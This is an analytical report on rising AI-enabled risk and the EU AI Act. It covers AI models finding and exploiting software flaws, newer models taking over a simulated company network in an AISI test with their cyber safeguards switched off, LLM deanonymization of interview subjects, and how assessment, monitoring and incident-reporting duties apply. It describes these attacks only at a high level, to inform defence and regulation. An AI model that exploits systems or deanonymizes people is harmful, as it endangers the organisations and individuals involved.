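Flaws in old code, like the labs' cryptographic weaknesses, were there all along. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview and showed that it could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system developed with unusual care. Ozment and Schechter's study had suggested that OpenBSD's supply of old flaws was running down. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

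Something similar happened that autumn to PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On 21 October its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The news leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had heard of no mass exploitation. Although the websites' owners had changed nothing, their risk rose within days because of what other people had learned, and it fell only as they installed the fixes.

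The scale is new too. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He blamed flaws that people had tolerated for too long, not new kinds of attack.

### One network, several generations of attacker

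Real networks change all the time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of better attackers. AISI came close to doing so with Zero Energy, a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take it over in any attempt. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The defences were the same, so the difference came from the attacker. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

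| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row show with 95% confidence that the model's success rate under these conditions is at least 78% (0.05^(1/12), by the reasoning behind the rule of three). Even 78% would be a very large change from a model that never succeeded.

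The network was a hard target. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months on it, followed many recommended practices and did not plant a way in. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the models did not refuse requests that they would refuse from the public. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Nobody was defending the network, whereas an alert security team might have noticed an intruder who needed 15 hours. The test therefore overstates the chance that a member of the public could use these models to break into a well-staffed company, but is good evidence that a fixed set of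 defences can lose most of its value between one generation of models and the next.

### Published data

An organisation cannot fix a dataset it has already published. In 2006 Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, with the names removed, for a competition to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* that removing the names did little to protect subscribers. Someone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings and their approximate dates could pick out the right record 99% of the time, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Netflix cancelled a planned second competition in 2010, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

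That work required tables of ratings and dates. Language models can do the same with ordinary text, which makes far more old data vulnerable. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with identifying details removed. Within about two months, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reported that widely available models had linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published work, and in some cases to a single person. Li chose interviews that discussed research projects, so the rate for all 1,250 would be lower.

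*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs at matching anonymous online accounts on a larger scale. In the best case, the models identified 68% of the people, and nine out of ten of their identifications were correct. The best older method identified almost nobody at that accuracy. To check the answers, the researchers needed people whose identities they could establish, some of whom had publicly linked their own accounts. People who take more care to stay anonymous may be harder to find, but that may change, since anyone can try again on the same data when a better model appears.

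### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Defenders can use the same tools, and so far they appear to have used them more than attackers. Software makers issued patches at record rates in the months after June 2026, and by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a letter saying that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses, but warning that they had only a "limited window" to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Many of the signatories sell the tools they recommend, though their warning matches the government's.

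Defenders benefit most clearly when they find a weakness before anyone depends on the system. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was using HAWK, so the finding put nobody at risk and warned engineers in time. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is already choosing new ones. His exception is if AI breaks all the hard problems that such ciphers rely on.

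Societies can also adapt without any change to the technology. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides adaptive measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. A bank could respond to voice cloning by no longer accepting a voice alone, using software to detect clones, and refunding customers who lose money. Each measure would lower the risk from the same verification software. But adaptation takes time and money. Journalists showed in early 2023 that cloned voices could open bank accounts, and more than two years later some institutions still relied on voiceprints.

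Another objection is that only the added risk should count. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that assessments of the danger of an open-weight model should compare it with what people could do using existing technology, taking existing defences into account. Findings from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre give this some support. It reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but found that they exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

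Yet added risk includes more than new capabilities. The NCSC also found that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. If the cost of an attack falls by nine tenths and criminals respond by launching ten times as many, expected losses rise tenfold even though the type of attack is not new. The comparison can help decide whether to release or restrict a new model, but an assessed system has to be judged on total risk. A bank deciding whether to keep its voice check needs to know how much risk its customers face overall, however much of it comes from a particular model.

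Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on how quickly defenders can repair a flaw. Suppose attackers would find it after A days and defenders after D days, and that repairing it everywhere takes r days. Then the system is exposed for

D + r − A

days, if that number is positive. This is close to Mosca's rule, with the attackers' discovery in place of the broken cipher. Let A be 600 and D be 400, and let r be the 87 days that organisations typically take to patch flaws known to be under attack. The repair is complete on day 487, well before the attackers find the flaw. Now suppose AI makes both sides ten times faster at finding flaws. Attackers need 60 days and defenders 40, but the repair still takes 87, so the system is exposed for 67 days. Defenders are still first to find the flaw, but they would have to repair it within 20 days to stay safe.

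Repair is hard to speed up because much of it is not technical. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attack is a technical problem and defence a political one. A hospital that lets an agent patch its live systems risks shutting down a ward, whereas a criminal has little to lose from a failed attempt. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less of their networks to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Few organisations patch nearly that quickly.

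If the defenders had a head start, with sole access to the faster tool, they would find the flaw on day 40 and finish the repair on day 127, more than 15 months before the attackers found it. This is the best argument for giving software makers early access to a powerful model, as long as they use the time to repair what it finds. The provider of a hosted AI system can do well even without a head start, because r may be a day or less. For a medical device that needs a technician's visit, r may be months, and a published dataset never gets repaired.

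## What does a conformity assessment certify, and when must it be repeated?

A conformity assessment under the AI Act shows that a particular version of a system met the law's requirements for a particular purpose when it was assessed. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. A certificate from a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to do these assessments) expires after four or five years at most. If the system has not changed, a rise in its risk does not in itself require a new assessment.

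### Which systems need an assessment

Under the EU AI Act, only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, and Annex III lists these uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law requires an independent body to assess the product.

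*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues, 2026) criticises the Act's dependence on other laws. Whether the AI in a product counts as high-risk depends on how strictly an existing law treats the product, and that law may take little account of risks specific to AI. All four work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessment organisations, so they know the procedures well but also have a professional stake in them.

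A provider can still conclude that a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this conclusion, and the authorities can challenge it.

"High-risk" is therefore a legal category, not a measured level of R(t). A tool that ranks job applicants is in the category however well it works, and a general-purpose chatbot is normally outside it however dangerous it becomes. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models do not include a conformity assessment, so, as CERRE points out, a general-purpose system has no assessed baseline for comparison with later versions. It is unclear whether a company turns its chatbot into a high-risk system when its personnel staff start using it to compare job candidates.

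### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements. The provider must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, make the system log events automatically, give deployers clear instructions, enable people to oversee the system, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Some of these requirements concern the future. Risk management must continue throughout the system's life, and the system must perform consistently over that time. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse. Under the definition published by the European Commission, such misuse can result from interaction with other AI systems. An assessor can check whether the provider has planned for these risks, but cannot yet know whether the plan will work.

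The European Commission's *Article 43* determines who carries out the assessment. For biometric systems, the choice of assessor depends on harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows these technical standards can presume that it meets the legal requirements they cover.

| System | Who assesses it | When the result expires |
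|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider | Never |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Never for self-assessment; after four years at most for a certificate |
| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body | After four years at most |
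| AI in products covered by Annex I | Whoever the product's own law requires | After five years at most for a notified body's certificate |

In a self-assessment under Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system and compares the technical documentation with the requirements. It also confirms that the design process and the plans for post-market monitoring match the documentation. Nobody outside the company has to see any of this before the system goes on sale.

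According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can access the training and test data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the body, it must carry out its own. As a last resort, it can also examine the trained model, including its parameters.

Self-assessment is cheaper, and a provider usually knows its system better than an outsider, but the provider profits from a favourable result. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas of Annex III, after considering how well self-assessment protects people and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

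Notified bodies have a conflict of interest too, since the provider normally chooses and pays them. Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars have criticised this relationship. The July 2026 amendments, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), changed the arrangement in a small number of cases. If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is now responsible for the assessment and entrusts it to a notified body. The company still pays for the assessment. Because the rule excludes products covered by Annex I, it will mainly affect biometric systems.

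### What the result covers, and for how long

After a successful assessment, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The mark is the provider's own statement that the system meets the requirements, though buyers may mistake it for a public authority's approval.

A conformity assessment applies to the version of the system described in the technical documentation, and only to its intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. The provider can define that purpose in advertising as well as in the instructions and documentation. If a vendor assesses a tool for selecting shop assistants and then advertises it for selecting managers, the assessment does not cover the advertised purpose.

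The documentation also contains what engineers call the risk file: the risks the provider identified, the measures taken against them, and dated test reports. All of this describes what the provider knew at the time.

Only certificates from notified bodies expire. The European Commission's *Article 44* limits them to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, and allows extensions only after a re-assessment. A provider that assesses its own system has no certificate, only a declaration, which it must keep for ten years and update as appropriate. Article 47, which governs declarations, sets no expiry date. If nobody modifies a self-assessed recruitment tool, the Act never requires a second assessment.

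If people found flaws in AI systems at the rate Alexopoulos and colleagues observed in open-source software, they would find most hidden flaws before even a four-year certificate expired. Nobody has measured this rate for AI systems, and for language models it could be much higher.

A notified body can act before a certificate expires. It audits the provider periodically and may test the system again. If it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider corrects the fault by a set deadline. This rule applies even if the system has not changed, so a provider could in principle lose its certificate because of a new exploit.

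Much depends in practice on how often notified bodies audit providers, but Annex VII does not set a frequency, and it leaves new tests to the notified body's discretion. The July 2026 amendments extended Annex VII's audit rules to AI in Annex I products. The audits do not cover most Annex III uses, because providers of those systems assess themselves.

### What counts as a substantial modification

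A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a deployer or another company makes the change, that company takes on the provider's duties, including the assessment. Under the amended Act, the original provider must help that company, including by disclosing the system's known limitations and the ways it can fail.

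Who decides whether a change is substantial depends on who assessed the system. If a notified body issued a certificate, the provider must tell that body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. A provider that assesses its own system makes this decision itself, although the authorities may later disagree.

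Planned changes do not require a new assessment. Article 43(4) confirms this for systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. For example, a provider might plan to retrain a recruitment tool every year and commit to keeping the difference between the shares of men and women it shortlists below 3 percentage points. Retraining that leaves a difference of 2 points is within this plan, but retraining that leaves a difference of 5 points is outside it and may be a substantial modification.

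A broad plan therefore saves a provider from later assessments. CERRE calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice, because it determines who bears the cost of later re-assessment. A notified body can object to a plan so vague that it would permit almost anything, but in a self-assessment no outsider reviews the plan in advance.

The concept of substantial modification comes from older EU product law. The Commission's handbook on that law, the Blue Guide, treats a modified product as new if it meets three criteria, which CERRE sets out:

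- The product's original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
- Someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

The Blue Guide is not binding, and the AI Act differs from it in two respects. First, under the Act, a modified system needs a new assessment even if its current deployer simply continues to use it. Second, the Act's criterion for a substantial change is an effect on compliance, whose direction it does not specify, while the Blue Guide's criterion is an increase in risk. A change that makes a system safer could therefore count as substantial under a literal reading of the Act but not under the Blue Guide. When a new assessment is needed, the Blue Guide does not require the provider to repeat tests on aspects that the change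 did not affect.

### Four changes to a recruitment tool

CERRE applies the definition to a hypothetical retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later starts using it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are probably a substantial modification, because the tool now has a different purpose and nobody has validated it on the new data.

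Smaller changes are harder to classify. In one variant, the department retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications. The data are the same kind as before, but the tool's accuracy for different demographic groups may shift slightly. Whether this requires a new assessment depends mainly on the plan in the first one. If the plan covers such retraining and the results stay within its limits, no new assessment is necessary. Without a plan, even a small shift could affect compliance, because the data requirements include checking for bias.

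In another variant, the department uses settings that the vendor provides to change the weight the tool gives each criterion and to lower the score needed for the shortlist. Nobody alters the code or the training data, but the results can change a great deal. Suppose one applicant scores 80 for skills and 40 for unbroken employment, because she spent two years caring for a child, and another scores 70 and 90. The first applicant wins by 76 to 72 if skills count for 90% of the total, but loses by 68 to 76 if they count for 70%.

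The vendor could argue that it foresaw such changes because it built the settings. This argument is convincing only if the vendor also tested the range of weights that the settings allow. If it tested only the default weights, it foresaw that customers would change them but not how the changes would affect applicants. A vendor can avoid this problem by limiting the settings to the range it has tested.

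The vendor may also replace the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, which changes the tool's accuracy significantly. Of the smaller changes, this one has the strongest case for a new assessment, because the old tests were run on a different model. However, a more accurate model may reduce the risk, and the change would then not be substantial under the Blue Guide. CERRE leaves the question open and says the answer depends on whether such an update was anticipated in the first assessment. A plan that merely permits "newer versions" should not be enough, because models can differ greatly from one generation to the next.

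In the remaining variant, the retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies, including managerial ones. The tool is the same and still ranks external applicants, so its use remains in the same Annex III category. But the vendor assessed it for entry-level jobs, and ranking shop assistants well is no evidence that it ranks accountants well. CERRE finds the law ambiguous when a purpose expands within one category, and asks the Commission to clarify how large an expansion must be to count.

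### Events that change the risk but not the system

Suppose instead that applicants discover a trick that puts almost any CV on the tool's shortlist, and share it online. The retailer's rankings quickly become nearly worthless, and honest applicants lose interviews to people who know the trick. But the vendor does not have to repeat its assessment, because nobody has changed the tool and so there is no substantial modification. The same would be true if a new AI program made it easy for any applicant to find such tricks.

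In the earlier example, publishing the exploit would not raise the question of a new assessment. The vendor's patch would, because it changes the system, even though it lowers the risk. If the patch affects compliance, a literal reading of the Act could penalise the provider for repairing the system.

The Blue Guide makes this outcome less likely, because it treats software updates and repairs as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. According to CERRE, the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act also calls for checking whether an update introduces new or greater risks, including whether it opens new routes of attack or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. The same criteria would be useful for assessing the effect of a new attack tool, but the draft applies them only to updates.

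CERRE's own proposal for guidelines under the AI Act has a similar limit, because it has no category for events outside the system. It would classify changes to the model, the surrounding software, safeguards, and arrangements for human oversight, which would help a provider judge a change that someone has made.

There are good reasons to base the rule on changes to the system. A provider usually knows when it has changed its own system and can assess the new version before releasing it. Reports of new attacks appear constantly, and many are irrelevant to any given product. If every published exploit required a new assessment, a provider might spend weeks on documents while customers waited for a patch. The Act instead covers new attacks through separate duties to monitor systems and correct faults. But the declaration, and usually the certificate, stays valid in the meantime, so a buyer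 cannot tell from either whether the risk has risen since the assessment.

The rule works less well when several systems depend on one another. In CERRE's hospital example, neither the updated risk scorer nor the ward monitor that relies on it is likely to need a new assessment, even though the monitor's alarms may now come too late. CERRE concludes that it is then unclear which system counts as modified, or who is responsible.

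According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification cover connected systems and AI agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. This may bring more combinations into the high-risk category, but a provider would still have to work out whether an update to one system in a combination requires a new assessment of another.

### When is an updated system still the same system?

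In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) argues that the Act relies on an unstated theory of identity. Under this theory, the first assessment defines the system, monitoring checks that it still fits the definition, and a substantial modification makes it legally a new system. Ferrario illustrates the difficulty with a hospital tool that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the tool every night for about a month, adds rules to reduce unfairness between age groups, and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers also make changes that the provider does not oversee.

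The tool's accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists that it is the same system. But clinicians notice that it now gives the same explanation for different patients, which makes the explanations useless in conversations with families. Many of the clinicians want a full re-assessment. Whether one is needed matters to all twelve institutions in the country that have licensed the tool.

Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same over time if it keeps its function, its trustworthiness profile (the standards by which people judge whether it works properly) and its trustworthiness level (its overall performance against those standards). The new fairness rules and explanations changed the triage tool's profile, so by this test it is not the same system unless the provider planned the changes.

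If resistance to attack is one of the standards in this test, a new exploit can lower a system's trustworthiness level while its code stays the same. The system would then no longer count as the same system, though Ferrario does not draw this conclusion. A legal rule based on this test could require a new assessment after a serious exploit, which Article 3(23) does not.

Such a rule would need some tolerance, since measured performance varies from month to month and almost every system would otherwise fail. Combining all the standards into one score, as the trustworthiness level does, would also be risky. If accuracy rises from 90 to 95 while a fairness score falls from 70 to 65, their average is still 80, although some people are now worse off. Ferrario presents the framework as a way to clarify decisions and has not tested it as a compliance procedure.

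The framework also applies to copies of a system at a single point in time. If one of the twelve institutions alters its copy of the triage tool, safety evidence from that copy may not apply to the other eleven. Ferrario finds that the Act itself has no test for whether two copies count as the same system. To make copies easier to compare, Ferrario recommends that providers report performance in a standard form and describe the intended purpose precisely enough to test.

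These questions arise routinely for systems that keep learning. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argued that the Act assumes a system's behaviour will stay within the limits assessed. The exemption for planned changes makes this a requirement, because it covers learning only if the provider described the effects beforehand. A provider can do this for a tool that retrains on one kind of data and reports a few error rates. It is much harder for an AI agent that learns new ways of working from each customer, because the provider may be unable to list the possible changes in advance, let alone set limits for them.

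### Small changes that add up

A series of minor updates can have the same effect as one large change without triggering a new assessment. Suppose a provider treats an update as minor if it lowers the tool's accuracy by less than 1 percentage point for every age group. Twelve monthly updates that each lower accuracy for older applicants by half a point would lower it by 6 points in total, and the provider would have classified every one as minor.

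As a backstop, CERRE suggests periodically reviewing whether a series of small updates has together become a substantial modification, but it warns that these reviews would add to providers' costs. A cheaper safeguard would be to compare each update with the version originally assessed, instead of with the previous month's version. In the example, the loss would reach 1 point at the second update, and the provider would have to examine it then. The Act's definition is consistent with this approach because it uses the initial assessment as its reference point, but it refers to "a change" and does not mention a series.

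CERRE otherwise wants routine updates to remain exempt, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient rule, were among the members that supported or contributed to its work. The argument is still reasonable, because a provider that delays a security patch to avoid a new assessment leaves its users exposed.

### The timetable and the missing guidelines

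The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for AI in Annex I products. The July 2026 amendments moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, because standards were late and some countries had not yet set up the necessary authorities. The amendments did not postpone Article 43, but it has little effect until there are requirements to assess systems against.

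The amendments also removed machinery from the products that the Act's assessment rules cover directly. The Commission must instead add comparable AI requirements to the separate law on machinery, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Notified bodies that already assess other products may for now also assess the AI in them if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

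Providers still lack official guidance on many of the borderline cases. On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, with further guidelines to follow, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). In June, CERRE reported that guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation. The July amendments set deadlines in August and September 2027 for guidance on overlaps with product law and on post-market monitoring, but none for guidance on substantial modification.

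One question for the guidelines is how to treat live tests. Providers often send an updated version to a random share of their users and compare its results with the current version's. CERRE notes that such a test could count either as research or as putting a modified system into service. In the second case, a provider might need a new assessment before collecting the evidence that would show whether the update was safe.

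There is no record yet of the high-risk rules in practice, so nobody knows how often notified bodies will refuse certificates, what share of updates providers will treat as substantial, or how often the authorities will disagree with the providers. A four-year certificate issued on the day the rules take effect for Annex III uses could remain valid until December 2031, so evidence on what re-assessments find may be about five years away.

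## What must happen when a certified system is unchanged but its risk has risen?

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must keep managing the system's risks after the assessment, even if nobody changes the system. The provider must also monitor how the system performs, correct it if it no longer meets the requirements, and report serious incidents. Authorities can order measures against a system that presents a risk, even if it complies with the Act. But most of these duties begin only when somebody notices a problem, and the Act does not clearly require anyone to follow advances in technology outside the system.

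The recruitment tool and the CV trick described earlier show how the duties work. Suppose a vendor does its own conformity assessment of the tool and starts selling it in January 2028. On 6 March, someone publishes the trick, which gets almost any CV shortlisted. A retailer with shops in several EU countries uses the tool to decide whom to interview, and nobody has altered the tool.

The example has to be set in the future because the duties have little practical effect yet. According to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, incident reporting starts at the same time as the other high-risk requirements, which for recruitment tools means December 2027. The July 2026 amendments did not formally postpone the articles on monitoring, incident reports and the authorities' powers, but those articles mostly concern high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply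 until December 2027.

### Risk management and resistance to attack

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to repeatedly identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, and evaluate any others that monitoring reveals. The provider must then take measures until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. According to *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, providers must regularly update these measures to reflect new findings and experience from use. Once the trick is public, it is a known risk, so the vendor cannot rely on a risk file from 2027 that omits it.

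Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information. The risk from this trick is covered, because the vendor can probably change how the tool ranks CVs and can at least warn its customers. A bigger weakness is that Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before it goes on the market but does not explicitly require tests afterwards. The vendor could therefore add the trick to its risk file and judge the risk acceptable without trying the trick on its own tool.

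The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their results by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, protective measures must address inputs designed to make a model err. Applicants are allowed to submit a CV but not to manipulate the ranking, so the trick appears to fall within this rule. It is less clear whether the tool stopped complying on 6 March.

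The vendor would argue that Article 15 concerns how a system is "designed and developed", and that it built the tool to resist the attacks known in 2027. An authority would reply that a system must perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, and that a tool any applicant can fool is not resilient. The authority has the better argument, because a requirement that lasts for the lifecycle would mean little if only the original design counted. But the Act requires an "appropriate" level of security, not perfect security. The UK AI Security Institute defeated the safeguards of every system it tested, so few systems built on language models could comply if one working attack made a system non-compliant.

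Accuracy is easier to measure, and the provider must declare it in the instructions for use. Suppose the vendor declared that 90% of shortlisted applicants meet the job's requirements, and the figure falls to 60% once the trick spreads. This drop is strong evidence of non-compliance, whatever the vendor knew when it designed the tool. The vendor could object that it measured the 90% on honest applications.

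The July 2026 amendments added Article 42(3). In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. A provider could then argue that its system still complies even though attackers regularly defeat it.

### When must the vendor repair the tool?

The vendor's duties depend on whether the tool still complies. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to consider its system non-compliant must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the deployers. If the provider becomes aware that the system presents a risk, it must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities, but this part of Article 20 does not expressly require a repair. It also refers to "the nature of the non-compliance", which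 implies that any system presenting a risk is non-compliant. A vendor convinced that its tool complies could therefore report the trick and argue that it need do nothing more.

The European Commission's *Article 79* takes the term "presents a risk" from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, where it means potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The AI Act applies the term to health, safety and fundamental rights. A small rise in R(t) may therefore require no action.

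If an authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents such a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies. If the system does not, the authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does not, the authority must ban or restrict the system on its national market. If neither the Commission nor another country's authority objects within three months, the measure counts as justified.

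The Future of Life Institute's *Article 82* covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. If the authority finds such a risk, it must order all appropriate measures to remove it, and the Commission then reviews the order. This power is the best answer to the criticism that the Act is static, because the vendor cannot use a valid declaration of conformity as a defence. But the authority first has to learn of the problem and complete an evaluation, and the Act sets no time limit for either.

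### Who has to notice the attack?

The provider has the main responsibility. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to check that the system still complies. The data can come from deployers or from "other sources", which is broad enough to cover security research and public forums. But because the data concern the system's own performance, a provider that tracks error rates and customer complaints could plausibly claim to satisfy Article 72 without ever searching for published attacks.

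Performance data may not reveal the trick. The tool scores a manipulated CV as highly as an excellent one, so average scores might even rise. The retailer may first notice the problem when its managers meet applicants who lack the experience the managers expected from their scores.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor a system on the basis of the provider's instructions, so the provider has considerable influence over what the retailer looks for. If the instructions call for a monthly comparison of scores with interview results, the retailer could discover the trick in April. With only a yearly comparison, the trick could work until the following spring. By then some of the evidence may be gone, because deployers have to keep the tool's automatic logs for only six months unless the intended purpose or another law calls for longer.

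The vendor must describe its monitoring in a plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act let the Commission adopt a binding template for these plans, but the European Union removed this power in July 2026, partly to let providers adapt their monitoring to their own organisations. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk requirements start for recruitment tools. The amendments did not change the duty to monitor. But a binding template could have required every provider to search for published attacks, and providers can ignore a voluntary one.

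The weakness may also lie in a general-purpose model that the vendor licensed from another company. Under the amended Article 25, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and help that the vendor needs to comply. They could agree that the supplier will tell the vendor about an attack within a day, but the Act does not specify this.

### The deadlines

Publishing the trick is not in itself a serious incident. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance repeats the Act's list of harms that count: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. For a recruitment tool, infringements of fundamental rights matter most. Suppose applicants over 50 normally get 20 of every 100 interviews, but the trick spreads mainly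 among younger people and the over-50s now get only 6. That could be indirect discrimination, which the vendor would have to report under the European Commission's *Article 73*. If honest applicants of all ages lose interviews equally, there may be nothing to report, even though the tool has become useless.

| Who must act | What starts the duty | What they must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
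| Deployer | Reason to consider that the system may present a risk when used as instructed | Inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use | Without undue delay |
| Provider | Reason to consider that the system does not comply | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | Immediately |
| Provider | Awareness that the system presents a risk | Investigate and inform the authority | Immediately |
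| Provider | Awareness of a serious incident | Report it to the authority | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| Authority | A serious-incident report | Take appropriate measures | 7 days |
| Provider or other company responsible | An order after a finding of non-compliance | Correct, withdraw or recall the system | As the authority decides, but 15 working days at most |
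| Provider or other company responsible | An order after a finding that a compliant system presents a risk | Remove the risk | As the authority decides |

Suppose the retailer notices on 20 March that older applicants are losing interviews and tells the vendor that day. The vendor has until 4 April to report, and the authority has until 11 April to take measures. If the authority has already completed its evaluation and orders a repair on 11 April, the vendor has 15 working days to make it, until early May. The deadlines therefore allow more than six weeks after the retailer's discovery and eight after publication, while applicants could use the trick from the first day. A cooperative vendor would act much sooner, because Article 20 requires it to correct a non-compliant tool immediately. The retailer must also suspend its use of a risky tool. The deadlines matter most when the vendor disputes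 that anything is wrong.

The shortest deadline, two days to report a widespread infringement, might apply before anyone has suffered harm. A widespread infringement is an act or omission contrary to EU law that has harmed, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests in at least two other member states. The vendor sells its tool in several countries, so the deadline would apply if its failure to fix the trick broke the law and was likely to harm applicants there. The publication alone would not count, because it is not the vendor's act.

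Apart from that exception, reports come after harm has occurred. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives early detection of risks as the first aim of reporting. A report can provide early warning for other users of the same system, but not for the applicants who have already lost interviews. For medical devices, which have their own reporting rules, the AI Act requires providers to report only infringements of fundamental rights.

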